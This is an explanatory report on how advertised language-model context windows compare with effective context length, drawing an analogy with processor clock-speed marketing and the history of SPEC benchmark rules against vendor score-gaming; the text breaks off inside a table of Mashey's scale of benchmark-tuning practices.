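# Advertised Specifications and Effective Performance of Language Models

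## Context windows and effective context length

Companies that sell language models describe each one with a few figures, which are its price, some test scores, the date its training data end, and its context window. The context window is the largest amount of text that a model or service accepts in one call. It is a headline specification, a single advertised figure that buyers use as a proxy for performance, much as buyers of personal computers once used processor clock speed. Companies advertise windows of about one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words, for the leading models of late 2026. The effective context length, by contrast, is the longest input at which a model still reaches a stated score on a stated task.

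### Tokens, windows and attention

A token is the unit of text that a language model processes. It can be a character, a whole word or part of a word. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are 60 to 80 English words. Sound and pictures also use tokens. In Google's Gemini models, each second of video uses 263 tokens, so an hour uses about 947,000 and nearly fills a one-million-token window.

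The average amount of text per token differs between models because each developer chooses its own tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it warned customers that the new tokenizer could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same text as before. At that rate, a window still advertised as one million tokens holds only as much text as about 740,000 of the old tokens did.

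A context window has to hold everything in the call: the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, any tool results, and the model's own answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* specification therefore lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens but a maximum input of 922,000, with the other 128,000 set aside for output. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to working memory. The comparison holds in one respect that newcomers often miss: the model has no access to anything outside the current call unless the application stores it and sends it again.

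Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, relate tokens to one another through an operation called attention. To choose the next token, the model compares the current position with the earlier tokens in the window and gives each one a score. It converts the scores into weights that sum to one, then blends the stored content of those tokens in proportion to their weights. It repeats this in dozens of layers. Because the weights sum to one, each token added to the window leaves less weight for the others.

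Attention also makes long inputs computationally demanding. For a sequence of T tokens, the number of comparisons in each layer grows in proportion to T², so going from 4,000 tokens to 8,000 roughly quadruples it. Other parts of the computation grow only in proportion to T, as the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka explains, so *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) overstates the growth when it says that doubling the length quadruples the resources needed for the whole model.

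Memory is the other cost. To avoid repeating work, the model keeps two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token in each layer. Raschka gives the size of this store, the KV cache, as

2 × B × N × T × H × d × b bytes,

where B is the number of sequences in progress at once, N the number of layers that keep such a store, T the number of tokens, H the number of key-value heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) in each layer, d the length of each list and b the bytes per number. Take an invented model with 60 layers, 8 heads, lists of 128 numbers and 2 bytes per number. One user's sequence needs about 2 gigabytes at 8,000 tokens and 246 gigabytes at one million, about three times the memory of an 80-gigabyte accelerator chip. Newer designs shrink the store, but long contexts remain costly. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, measured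 three open-weight models on rented hardware and found that each generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one.

### Why deployers look at the window first

Deployers, who build products or workflows on a model, tend to check the context window first because it is a hard limit. If the material does not fit, the service may refuse the call, cut off the oldest text, drop some of the documents or replace them with a summary. Raschka singles out cutting text without notice as a risk because it can remove an instruction or a document's first definition, which in a contract may govern every later clause.

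The research group Epoch AI uses rules of thumb of 250 to 500 words per page, 4/3 tokens per word and 10 tokens per line of code. By these estimates, a 400-page court deposition is between 133,000 and 267,000 tokens long, so it may not fit in a 200,000-token window. A one-million-token window can hold the whole deposition, or about 100,000 lines of code.

Vendors market large context windows for work on long documents and codebases. In its March 2026 announcement, *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, Anthropic tells customers that they can load a whole codebase or thousands of pages of contracts and use them directly. In one testimonial, a firm with a code-review product reports that large changes did not fit in 200,000 tokens, so its software had to read them in pieces and lost track of dependencies between files. In another, a legal customer describes cross-referencing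 a 400-page deposition. Anthropic chose these testimonials, and they include almost no measurements, so they are better evidence of what buyers hope to do with a large window than of how well it works.

Long agent sessions are the most likely to reach the limit. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, issuing commands and reading the results. In the simplest setup, the software adds every command and result to the context. One customer in Anthropic's announcement reports using more than 100,000 tokens to search logs, databases and source code before the real work began. Images fill the window even faster. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that one million tokens cover at most half an hour of computer work for an agent whose history consists of screenshots.

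### The growth of advertised windows

| Date | Model | Advertised window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | GPT-1 | 512 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 2,048 |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 4,096 |
| 2023 | GPT-4, first version | 8,192 |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 | 100,000 |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, limited preview | 1,000,000 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 1,047,576 |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10,000,000 |
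| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 |

The early OpenAI figures come from Rickard's *The Context Length Observation*. Most of the figures for 2023 to 2025 come from Epoch AI and from software developer Simon Willison's log of long-context releases. The window doubled with each generation up to GPT-4, then grew more than a hundredfold in about a year. For models whose windows ranked among the ten longest at their release, Epoch AI fitted a growth rate of a factor of about 30 per year from mid-2023, with a 90% interval of 10 to 50.

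That rate was measured over a period that ended in June 2025, and it has not continued. The leading models still advertise about one million tokens, the size Google previewed with Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024. Thirtyfold annual growth from there would have taken windows past ten billion tokens by late 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) page lists one million tokens, and the third-party site AI Toolbox (2026) lists 1,048,576 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Open-weight models have caught up, and *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) puts GLM-5.3 in the same class as the closed models. Meta's Llama 4 Scout remains the outlier, with a claimed ten million. *Context Drought*, a 2026 issue of the Latent.Space newsletter, remarked that windows had grown by less than a factor of ten in two years, far more slowly than price, speed or quality had improved.

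### Four lengths that one model can have

"This model has a one-million-token context" can refer to any of several lengths.

The configured length is the longest sequence that the model's software will accept. A developer can raise this setting by adjusting how the model encodes the positions of tokens. The training length is the length of the sequences on which the developer trained the model. When the configured length exceeds the training length, the model will still produce an answer for the longer input, but, as Raschka notes, it may retrieve and combine information poorly at distances it never learned to handle.

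The served length is what a particular product or server accepts, and it can be well below the configured length. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 4.8 at one million tokens on its own platform and 200,000 on Microsoft's. When people run open models on their own machines, the served length is also often lower, usually because of limited memory. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tried to start the open model Qwen3-32B with a limit of 32,000 tokens. The launch failed, and the serving software estimated that it had room for about 12,200. The model ran after Verma lowered the limit to 30,000 and let the software use a larger share of the chip's memory. A default setting can reduce the served length even more than a memory shortage. Willison once gave a codebase of about 63,000 tokens to a Qwen model advertised at one million and got back a description of what looked like only the last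 file. A line in the usage report hinted at the cause, which was the hosting program's default limit of 2,048 tokens.

The last of these is the effective length, the longest input at which the model still does the job. For a given product, it cannot exceed the served length, which cannot exceed the configured length. The training length has no fixed place in that order. Configured and served lengths are software properties, so a deployer can look them up or find them by sending increasingly long inputs until the service refuses one. A deployer cannot look up the effective length in the same way, because it depends on what the model has to do with the text.

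### Defining effective context length

Given a task T, a way of scoring it, and a threshold t, a model's effective context length is the largest tested input length L such that the model scores at least t on T at every tested length up to L. This definition derives from *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which compared "claimed" and "effective" lengths using a single fixed threshold. Verma uses nearly the same definition.

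An invented example shows how much the threshold matters. Suppose a model scores 90 points at 8K tokens, 86 at 32K, 71 at 128K and 50 at 512K, with the 8K result as its short-text score.

| Threshold | Score required | Effective context length |
|---|---|---|
| 90 points | 90 | 8K |
| 85% of the short-text score | 76.5 | 32K |
| 70 points | 70 | 128K |
| 50 points | 50 | 512K |

The model and its answers are the same in every row. A critic who requires 85% of the short-text score can correctly report an effective context length of 32K, while a seller who accepts 50 points can correctly report 512K under the same definition.

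A threshold relative to the short-text score measures how well a model's performance holds up as the input grows, so a weak model can pass it easily. For example, a model that scores 40 points at 8K and 36 at 512K keeps 90% of its short-text score and has an effective length of 512K, though it gets most answers wrong at any length. An absolute threshold measures whether the model's work is good enough to use. Deployers usually care more about the absolute threshold, while researchers studying the effect of length have reason to prefer the relative one.

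Testing at only a few lengths limits how precisely anyone can report a model's effective context length. In the example, the model's score falls below the 85% threshold somewhere between 32K and 128K, and Verma recommends reporting that range instead of a point inside it. The score never fell below the 50-point threshold, so the effective length by that measure can only be reported as "at least 512K".

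The definition of effective length includes the words "at every tested length up to L" so that a lucky pass at a longer length does not hide a failure at a shorter one. Verma tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on following a chain of six variable assignments scattered through a long text. It succeeded in 30 of 30 trials at 2K, 9 of 30 at 16K and 10 of 30 at 28K. With a pass threshold of one third, the model passes at 2K, fails at 16K and passes again at 28K, where it succeeded in only one more trial than at 16K. Its effective length is therefore 2K, but would be 28K if the definition did not include those words.

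Changing the task can change the effective length as much as changing the threshold does. Verma also tested the same model on finding four planted facts, and it scored 30 out of 30 at every length up to 28K. At a threshold of 85%, Qwen3-8B therefore has an effective length of at least 28K for finding facts and one between 2K and 16K for following the chain. Thirty trials per length is a small sample, but a fall from 30 successes to 9 is far larger than chance would explain.

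Epoch AI found a larger gap in a stronger model. It estimated the input length at which each model's accuracy falls to 80%, averaged across two tests. One tests story comprehension, and the other tests retrieval of a passage from a long conversation that also contains a distractor, a similar passage that doesn't answer the question. The estimate for the June 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was about 877,000 tokens, partly extrapolated because the story test stopped at 192,000. On a version of the retrieval test with seven distractors instead of one, the same model scored above 80% only at the 8K setting. An effective length is therefore meaningful only when reported with its task and accuracy threshold.

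A deployer choosing between two models needs to know whether the one with the larger advertised context window will do better on a long contract, a large codebase or a day of agent work, and whether a good score on a laboratory test at some length predicts performance on that work. The deployer also needs to know what kind of testing gives a figure that a seller cannot easily inflate. Buyers of processors faced much the same questions about clock speed, and they had decades of measurements to help answer them.

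## Clock speed as a measure of processor performance

A processor works in time with a clock, an electrical signal that ticks at a steady rate. Clock speed is the number of ticks, or cycles, per second. A processor at 1.0 gigahertz (GHz), or 1,000 megahertz (MHz), runs through one billion cycles per second. In the 1990s and early 2000s, clock speed was the most prominently advertised specification of a personal computer.

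What the buyer wants to know is how long a program will take, and clock speed is one of three quantities that determine it. The lecture notes in the University of San Francisco's *Advanced Architecture* give the relation as

run time = instructions × average cycles per instruction ÷ clock speed.

Instructions are the basic operations that make up a program, such as adding two numbers or loading one from memory. The average number of cycles per instruction depends on the processor's design and the program.

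Suppose a program consists of ten billion instructions. A processor that runs at 1.0 GHz and averages 1.0 cycle per instruction finishes in 10 seconds. Another runs at 1.5 GHz but averages 1.8 cycles per instruction, so it takes 12 seconds, which is 20% longer although its clock is 50% faster. To finish in 10 seconds, the second processor would have to average 1.5 cycles per instruction.

Raising a processor's clock speed can itself increase the number of cycles per instruction, because main memory takes the same time to respond regardless of the processor's clock speed. If that time is 100 nanoseconds, a processor waiting for memory loses 100 cycles at 1.0 GHz and 150 cycles at 1.5 GHz. Partly for this reason, a faster clock seldom gave a proportional gain in performance. When Intel raised its Pentium from 166 to 200 MHz, an increase of 20%, Gwennap (1996) reported a performance gain of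 7 to 9%.

### How the Pentium 4 reached a high clock speed

Intel introduced the Pentium 4 at 1.5 GHz in November 2000, when the Pentium III ran at about 1.0 GHz. Most of the difference came from a deeper pipeline. A pipeline divides the handling of an instruction into stages, like an assembly line, and works on a different instruction in each stage. Each stage has to finish within one clock cycle, so dividing the work into more, shorter stages allows a faster clock.

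A full pipeline can complete at least one instruction per cycle, however long it is. The processor loses time when it has to empty the pipeline and start again, usually because of a branch, which is a point where the program continues in one of two places depending on a result that is not yet available. The processor predicts which place it will be and carries on from there. If the prediction is wrong, it discards every instruction it has started since the branch. The San Francisco notes give an example in which one instruction in six is a branch, the processor predicts correctly 95% of the time, and each wrong prediction wastes 15 cycles. The average loss is 15 × 0.05 ÷ 6, or 0.125 cycles per instruction, which adds 12.5% to the run time of a processor that would otherwise average one cycle per instruction.

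In the Pentium III, an instruction passed through 10 stages before the processor could detect a wrong guess. In the Pentium 4 it passed through 20, according to *The Microarchitecture of the Pentium 4 Processor*, by Intel's Hinton, Sager and colleagues. Intel had also improved the guessing, which removed about a third of the errors. If each error wasted twice as many cycles and there were two-thirds as many errors, the cycles lost would rise by a third. But each cycle was a third shorter, so the time lost would fall slightly. This rough calculation suggests that the design was a reasonable bet.

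The engineers acknowledged the trade-off, writing that a 50% increase in clock speed might yield only a 30% increase in performance, which implies about 15% more cycles per instruction. They also published Intel's measurements of a 1.5 GHz Pentium 4 against a 1.0 GHz Pentium III. The last column here divides the Pentium 4's relative speed by 1.5, the ratio of the clock speeds, to show how much work it did per cycle compared with the Pentium III.

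| Task | Speed (Pentium III = 1) | Work per cycle (Pentium III = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Content-creation software | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| Integer programs | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| MP3 encoding | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Video editing | 1.38 | 0.92 |
| 3D games | 1.43 | 0.95 |
| Video encoding | 1.47 | 0.98 |
| Floating-point programs | 1.75 | 1.17 |

The measured gains ranged from 13% to 75%, whereas a buyer going by clock speed would have expected 50% on every program. Floating-point programs, which do scientific and engineering arithmetic, gained more than the clock alone could explain because the Pentium 4 also had a faster connection to memory and fetched data before the program needed it. Intel ran these tests on its own product, so they probably do not understate the gains.

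Raising the clock speed also produced more heat. Hennessy's *Computer Architecture* (2012), a standard textbook, states that the power a chip uses to switch its transistors is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × clock speed. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, so power rises much faster than clock speed. The San Francisco notes estimate that a 30% faster clock roughly doubles power and heat. The first Pentium 4 used 55 watts at 1.5 GHz, which left limited room for growth.

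In The Register's *Happy 40th birthday, Intel 4004!* (2011), Intel's Pawlowski partly conceded that marketing had shaped the design: "It may have been a marketing decision, but that's what people bought". The journalist Harris went further in *Marketing blunders of our time* (2006) and wrote that Intel told its engineers to make the chip faster rather than better, but named no source.

Clock speed was also a defensible measure on engineering grounds. In a December 1999 editorial for the trade newsletter Microprocessor Report, Linley Gwennap argued that designs with high clock speeds were delivering the best performance, and added that "megahertz sell". A 700 MHz Alpha processor had 3.5 times the clock speed of IBM's 200 MHz Power3 and three times its score on integer programs, so comparing the two chips by clock speed alone would have been nearly right.

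### Apple's demonstration

On July 18, 2001, at the Macworld Expo in New York, Apple's chief executive Steve Jobs ran the same Photoshop job on two computers. A Mac with an 867 MHz PowerPC G4 processor finished in 45 seconds. A PC with a 1.7 GHz Pentium 4 took 82 seconds. Jobs called the belief that the computer with the higher clock speed must be faster "the megahertz myth". Low End Mac, a site for Mac users, reported that the PC took more than twice as long as the Mac on a video job.

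Apple attributed the result to pipeline length, which was seven stages in the G4 and 20 in the Pentium 4, but that is unlikely to be the main reason. Multiplying time by clock speed shows that the G4 used about 39 billion cycles on the job and the Pentium 4 about 139 billion, or 3.6 times as many. Yet in Intel's tests the Pentium 4 did at most 25% less work per cycle than a Pentium III with half as many stages. Much of the gap probably came from the G4's vector unit, which applies one instruction to several numbers at once, and from how well Adobe had tuned Photoshop for each chip.

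The obvious objection is that Apple had chosen the task. USS Clueless' *Megahertz Myth* (2002) dismissed an earlier Apple comparison, also run on Photoshop filters, and said an honest benchmark meant one "not done by Steve Jobs". In its press release that day, Apple (2001) advertised a lead of "up to 83 percent" over the same Pentium 4, but for a Mac with two 800 MHz processors. It described the test only as "commonly used operations" in Photoshop, which gave outsiders little to check. A single 867 MHz processor had just shown a lead of 82% on stage, so either the second processor added almost nothing or Apple had used different operations.

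The winner varied in tests by other people. Coffee (2001), in *Clock Speed Is Not Output*, cited results in which two 500 MHz G4s together beat a 1.4 GHz Pentium 4 at graphics and games. Testers quoted in OSNews' *Dual AthlonMP 1.5 GHz Significantly Outperforms Dual G4 1 GHz* found that Apple's fastest machine ran the video program After Effects more slowly than a PC with two AMD Athlon processors, and much more slowly in most tests. Apple had refuted the rule that a higher clock speed means a faster chip by showing that a chip with half the clock speed can win, but its demonstration did not help predict which chip would be faster for a given buyer's work.

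### Ratings meant to replace clock speed

Five years earlier, four of Intel's competitors, AMD, Cyrix, IBM Microelectronics and SGS-Thomson, had tried to replace clock speed as the measure of a processor's performance. Their *Processor Performance Rating (P-rating) Specification* (1996) rated a chip by the clock speed of the Intel Pentium that it could match. IBM Microelectronics' *Four companies announce new, simplified method for consumers to measure microprocessor performance* (1996) compared judging a chip by its megahertz to judging a car by its engine speed, when drivers care about its speed on the road.

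To find the rating, a company built two PCs from the same parts, one with its own chip and one with a Pentium. It ran Winstone 96, a benchmark of 13 common applications, three times on each PC and averaged the scores. It tested Pentiums at several speeds and lowered their scores by 1.5% to allow for random variation. In the specification's example, Pentiums at 100 and 120 MHz had adjusted scores of 55.0 and 58.4. A competing chip that scored 57.1 beat the first but not the second, so its rating was P100.

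The ratings matched performance on Winstone. Gwennap reported that Cyrix's P200+, a 150 MHz chip, beat a 200 MHz Pentium by 3 to 5%. But Winstone consisted largely of office software, and in 1997 the next chips from AMD and Cyrix did well on it but performed worse than Intel's in Photoshop and 3D graphics. The scale also changed when Cyrix adopted a newer Intel chip as its reference. After that, a 150 MHz chip of the new design was rated PR166, although it was faster than a 150 MHz chip of the old design, which was rated PR200.

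The rating never caught on. A few years later, AMD and the market research firm IDC said in ITBusiness.ca's *Is Megahertz Enough?* that buyers found the rating confusing and that it did not reflect how each of them used a computer. They also said it lacked credibility within the industry because every company rated its own chips and no third party checked the results.

AMD tried again in October 2001, naming a new processor the Athlon XP 1800+ and putting its clock speed, 1.53 GHz, in the fine print (eWeek, *AMD Rolls Out Athlon XP*, 2001). AMD derived these model numbers from 14 benchmarks instead of one, but it still assigned them itself. Officially, the numbers compared each chip with AMD's earlier Athlons (InternetNews, *AMD Bows Its Own XP with Athlon*), but few people read them that way. *Athlon XP Passes 2GHz* (Halfhill, 2002) described them as comparisons with the Pentium 4's clock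 speed.

The review site AnandTech tested the new chips on SYSmark 2001, a benchmark of office and media software. A selection of its results shows where clock speed was a good measure of performance and where it was not.

| Processor | Clock speed (GHz) | SYSmark 2001 score |
|---|---|---|
| Pentium 4 | 1.5 | 155 |
| Pentium 4 | 1.8 | 179 |
| Pentium 4 | 2.0 | 191 |
| Athlon XP 1500+ | 1.33 | 181 |
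| Athlon XP 1800+ | 1.53 | 198 |

The Athlon XP 1500+ had the slowest clock of the five chips but beat the 1.8 GHz Pentium 4. On this benchmark, AMD's model numbers, if anything, understated its chips' performance. However, AnandTech had applied a patch because one of the test programs used certain vector instructions only on chips that identified themselves as Intel's. Without the patch, the 1800+ scored 182, about the same as the 1.8 GHz Pentium 4.

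AnandTech still disliked the scheme because uninformed buyers would take "1800+" to mean 1.8 GHz. Tom's Hardware's *High-Flying*, a review of the later Athlon XP 3200+, complained that AMD was still basing the numbers on an old 1.4 GHz Athlon and benchmarks up to four years old.

### Why buyers kept using clock speed

By then the industry was well aware of clock speed's faults. IDC and AMD blamed its survival mainly on the lack of an accepted alternative. Everyone understood the number, and it spared buyers from working through a growing list of obscure specifications. More computer buyers were also newcomers, and more bought directly from the manufacturer with no adviser.

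Roger Kay, an IDC analyst, told eWeek that PC makers also cared a lot about clock speed, perhaps more than consumers did. IBM and Gateway had just disclosed that they were phasing out Athlon processors in favour of the Pentium 4. Apple campaigned for years against clock speed as a measure of performance but "didn't have much success", according to Fortune's *Intel chips help Apple play to its strengths* (2006).

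Buyers also had a better reason to rely on clock speed, which is that it often predicted performance. The first PC processors were so similar inside that clock speed was the main difference between them. It remained a good guide within a single design. When AnandTech tested six Pentium 4s between 1.5 and 2.0 GHz, their SYSmark scores were in the same order as their clock speeds, and the fastest chip had a 33% higher clock speed than the slowest and performed 23% better. Clock speed was also a fair guide over time. Between 1986 and 2003, according to Hennessy, the clock speed of the fastest microprocessors rose by almost 40% a year and their performance by 52%, so a new computer with a higher clock speed was nearly always faster than the old one. Buyers went wrong when they also used clock speed to choose between two current designs.

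### Heat and the end of the race

According to Harris, Intel's George Alfs told *PC World* that the Pentium 4's design could reach 10 GHz in its lifetime. The design reached 3.8 GHz, in a version with a pipeline lengthened to 31 stages. In October 2004 Intel cancelled the 4.0 GHz model and announced that it would focus on larger on-chip memory and dual-core chips, as The Register's *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium* (2004) reported.

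Intel gave no specific reason at the time, but Semiconductor Digest (2004) reported an analyst's view that power and heat were to blame. Pawlowski later supported this view, telling The Register that Intel's server customers had refused to go above 130 watts per processor and that AMD's Opteron was performing well on less power. The textbook puts the practical limit of air cooling at about 130 watts for a chip roughly 1.5 centimetres on a side.

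After 2003, clock speeds grew by less than 1% a year. Single-processor performance kept improving by up to 22% a year because engineers found ways to do more in each cycle. Intel's Core 2, released in 2006 and descended from a laptop chip, matched the Pentium 4 at little more than half the clock speed.

Manufacturers also began to put several cores, each a complete processor, on one chip. The run-time formula describes one core, but with several cores the run time also depends on how much of the program can run in parallel. A program in which each step depends on the one before does not run faster with a second core. Some buyers multiplied cores by gigahertz and treated a four-core 3 GHz chip as a 12 GHz processor, which was a worse error than comparing processors by clock speed alone.

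### How well the analogy fits context windows

Context window size, like clock speed, makes an attractive headline specification. Both figures are normally true. The Pentium 4 did run at 1.5 GHz, and a model with an advertised window of one million tokens does accept about that much text on its developer's own service. Buyers can compare either figure across products in seconds without running a test. Each figure is only one factor in performance, so a seller can increase it by half, or tenfold, without a proportional improvement in the buyer's results.

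A context window is also a hard limit, and in this respect it is more like a computer's memory capacity than its clock speed. A slow processor can run the same program as a fast one but takes longer, whereas a model cannot process a document longer than its window in one call.

A buyer who moved from a 1.5 GHz to a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4 could expect most programs to run faster. A larger context window does not offer a similarly general improvement. Claude Opus 4.8 has a larger window on Anthropic's own platform than on Microsoft's, but there is no reason to expect a better answer there about a 50,000-token contract, which fits in both. The extra room matters only when the input exceeds the smaller limit and the model can make use of the added text.

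Language models also have no counterpart to the run-time formula. Engineers could identify and measure the factors that clock speed left out, then calculate a program's run time. No equation combines the length of a model's context window with other known quantities to give the probability that it will correctly answer a question about a contract. Intel's engineers could also estimate how much work per cycle they were giving up for a higher clock speed, whereas any loss of performance from a longer context window depends on how the developer extended it.

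Context windows have stayed near one million tokens since 2024, much as clock speeds plateaued after 2003. The similarity may not mean much, because air cooling set a physical ceiling on clock speed, while the obstacle to longer windows is largely the cost of memory and computation, which a customer can choose to pay.

The failed ratings may be the most useful part of the history for anyone who wants to replace the advertised context window with an effective context length. An effective length depends on the task and threshold used to measure it, just as a P-rating depended on its benchmark. In the second part of *Is Megahertz Enough?*, IDC and AMD asked for a measure administered by an independent body, with open methods and repeatable tests. They also wanted it to reflect how each buyer used a computer and to be as easy to understand as clock speed. These last two goals conflict because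 a single number can't predict performance for buyers who use their computers differently. The first Pentium 4, for example, was 13% faster than a Pentium III for one buyer and 75% faster for another.

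## Processor benchmark gaming and the rules against it

A measure much like the one IDC and AMD asked for already existed, though not for home PCs. In 1988 a few workstation makers founded the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit that publishes standard test programs, or benchmarks, and sets rules for running them and reporting the results. Its members include hardware and software companies, universities and researchers. SPEC says it was founded on the idea that "an ounce of honest data is worth a pound of marketing hype". It has since had to change its tests and rules repeatedly because vendors, including its own members, found ways to raise their scores without making ordinary programs much faster.

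### Real programs instead of artificial ones

The popular benchmarks of the 1980s, such as Dhrystone and Whetstone, were small artificial programs that imitated the mix of operations in real software. Their scores depended heavily on the compiler, which translates a program's source code into processor instructions. A good compiler leaves out work that doesn't affect the program's output, so it removed the whole computation from some tiny benchmarks of the early 1980s that never used the results they computed.

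Dhrystone also spent an unusual share of its time copying one 30-character string. In *gcc as benchmark?*, a series of posts to an online discussion group, Mashey (1995) described how a compiler for Intel's i860 chip exploited this by padding the string to 32 characters, aligning it in memory and replacing the copying routine with four instructions. This raised the chip's Dhrystone scores by 30 to 40%. The program still ran correctly, but most programs could not benefit from the change because a compiler can rarely determine in advance what string a program will copy.

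John Mashey had helped to found SPEC, which took a different approach and built its suites mainly from programs that people actually used, such as the gcc compiler. SPEC supplies them as source code, and the tester compiles them, so the result reflects the processor, the memory and the compiler together. For each program, SPEC calculates

ratio = time on a reference machine ÷ time on the tested machine.

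The overall score is the geometric mean of the n ratios, meaning the nth root of their product. If one program becomes k times as fast and the others stay the same, the overall score rises by a factor of k^(1/n). In a suite of ten programs, making one program nine times as fast raises the overall score by about 25%.

SPEC's founders had trouble finding suitable programs. They agreed within a minute that Spice, a circuit simulator, would be an ideal test of floating-point arithmetic, so they checked it less closely than the other candidates. According to Mashey, the Spice job they chose turned out to be almost entirely integer work. They also had to give up on a chip-layout program because different machines produced different but acceptable layouts, and SPEC needed an answer it could check.

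*SPEC CPU2000* (Henning, 2000) gives an insider's account of how SPEC chose a later suite. In one week of February 1999, engineers from rival companies worked together on 34 candidate programs, of which only 19 ran on every system. Members then chose by vote. Henning, who worked for Compaq, admitted that a vendor's employee might be tempted to vote for programs that suited the vendor, but thought this had little effect because nobody knew how competitors' unreleased chips and compilers would perform. This is only partly reassuring, because a company that knows its next chip will have an unusually large cache (a store of fast memory) can guess which programs will suit it without knowing anything about its rivals.

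### Matrix300

SPEC's first suite, released in 1989, had ten programs. One, matrix300, only multiplied matrices. *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement, reports that matrix300 spent 99% of its run time in a single line of code, and that several companies bought or developed compiler technology to speed up that line.

In this technique, called blocking, the compiler reorganizes the multiplication so that the processor works on small blocks of each matrix that fit in its cache, and does as much as it can with one block before fetching the next from main memory. With an improved compiler, an IBM Powerstation 550 ran matrix300 at 729.8 times the speed of the reference machine, a VAX-11/780. This was more than nine times its score with the standard compiler. Eight of the ten programs ran no faster than before, and the machine's scores on the other nine programs, excluding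 matrix300, ranged from just over 30 to just over 140.

Mashey did not regard this as cheating. Blocking is a general technique that speeds up many programs with large matrices, and matrix300 was too easy a target. However, the compiler needed special settings for matrix300 and one other program. Blocking also defeated the purpose of the test, since SPEC had included matrix300 to exercise the memory system and the blocked version hardly used main memory.

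SPEC dropped matrix300 from its 1992 suite. Henning reports that by the time of CPU2000, members tended to vote against any candidate that looked like a code fragment rather than a complete application. SPEC had also insisted from the start on publishing every program's result as well as the average, so a careful reader could see that 729.8 was far out of line with the other results.

Replacing the whole suite every few years also limits gaming, because compiler writers need time to study the new programs. At the launch of the 1992 suite, someone complained of having only just got used to the old one, and a SPEC member replied that regular changes helped SPEC stay ahead of the tuning. But results from different suites are not directly comparable. In *Benchmarks Are Bunk*, an editorial in Microprocessor Report, Diefendorff (2000) objected that benchmarks which change fast enough to resist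 manipulation are useless for tracking performance over time.

### Base and peak results

The 1992 release had 20 programs, and vendors soon chose compiler settings, or flags, separately for each one. By late 1993 one vendor was using 18 flags for a single program in SPECfp92, the floating-point part of the release, and a different set for each of the other programs. Some vendors used flags that named the routines a compiler should merge into the surrounding code. Others let the compiler make assumptions that held for the benchmark but could make another program crash or give wrong answers. Few customers had the time or knowledge to tune their own software this way, so the scores overstated the performance they would get.

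SPEC responded by defining two kinds of result, base and peak. Under the CPU 2017 rules, a tester producing a base result must compile all programs in a suite that are written in the same language with the same compiler and the same flags, in the same order. The tester may not use flags that give the compiler information about the code that it has not derived from the source, or feedback-directed optimization, in which the compiler uses data from a trial run to compile the program again. For a peak result, the tester may use feedback and choose different flags for each program.

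SPEC intends the base result for users who care about speed but don't want to tune individual programs. The peak result is optional, but a tester who publishes one on SPEC's website must also publish the base result, and a tester who publishes one elsewhere must supply the base result on request. The gap between the two results shows how much of a system's performance depends on expert tuning.

The CPU 2017 rules also forbid flags that contain the names of a benchmark's files, routines or variables. With a few exceptions, flags may not change the size of the benchmark's data types. Some vendors had done this in 1993 because their chips handled larger numbers faster.

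Even a fair rule could change scores considerably. SPEC once clarified that testers could send the output of 072.sc, a spreadsheet program, to disk instead of the screen, which some vendors were already doing. According to *SPEC Changes Rules, Results Inflate*, Intel's new measurements for the same Pentium chip were 92% higher on that program, enough to raise the chip's overall integer rating by about 12%.

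Computers with several processors raised another problem, because some compilers could split one program among them. Mashey imagined a two-processor machine with a floating-point score of 20. Its processors might each score 11 alone, with a compiler that used both very well, or 20 alone, with a compiler that used only one. A customer with many separate jobs would get nearly twice as much work from the machine with the faster processors, but the published score would be the same for both. The CPU 2017 rules forbid such splitting in the suites that measure throughput and allow it in those that measure the speed of a single job.

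### The Intel compiler error and Mashey's scale

In January 1996, Intel's competitor Motorola found a mistake in how Intel's compiler handled eqntott, one of the six programs in SPECint92. Intel said in a statement, reproduced by CPU Shack, that a beta version of the compiler had skewed the results for Pentium chips of 100 MHz and above since September 1995, and for the Pentium Pro since its introduction in November. Intel's treatment of eqntott had raised the SPECint92 score by 15 to 18%. Because that score is a geometric mean of the six programs' results, eqntott must have been running 2.3 to 2.7 times as fast.

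Down To Earth's *A slip of speed* (2015), a reprint of a news item from the time, puts the exaggeration at only about 10%. Mashey suggested that the figures differ because a correct version of the same optimization would have kept part of the gain.

Neither Intel's own checks nor SPEC's check of the program's output had caught the error. Cliff Click, who posted from a Motorola address, explained that the faulty code could leave a loop too early and still produce the right answer with SPEC's input data. With other data, the answer might have been wrong.

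The incident prompted Mashey to set out a scale of what people do to improve benchmark scores, running from sensible to dishonest.

| Step | Practice | Mashey's comment or example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compile the benchmark with simple, standard settings | Many people work this way |
| 2 | Study the program and tune the settings, or rewrite the code where the rules allow it | Some customers with heavy computing needs do this |
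| 3 | Use the benchmark to find and fix general weaknesses in the compiler | Everybody does it, and it is good |
| 4 | Add new compiler options while tuning for the benchmark | Reasonable if other programs benefit, but less so as options for a single benchmark pile up |
| 5 | Add an optimization aimed at the benchmark that does little elsewhere | The i860 compiler's four-instruction string copy |
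| 6 | Make the compiler recognize the benchmark itself | A Fortran compiler that looked for the word "DONGARRA" and, if it found it, assumed the program was the Linpack benchmark |
| 7 | Use a targeted optimization that produces wrong code, which the benchmark happens not to expose | Code for Dhrystone that crashed if the string began at a different place in memory |

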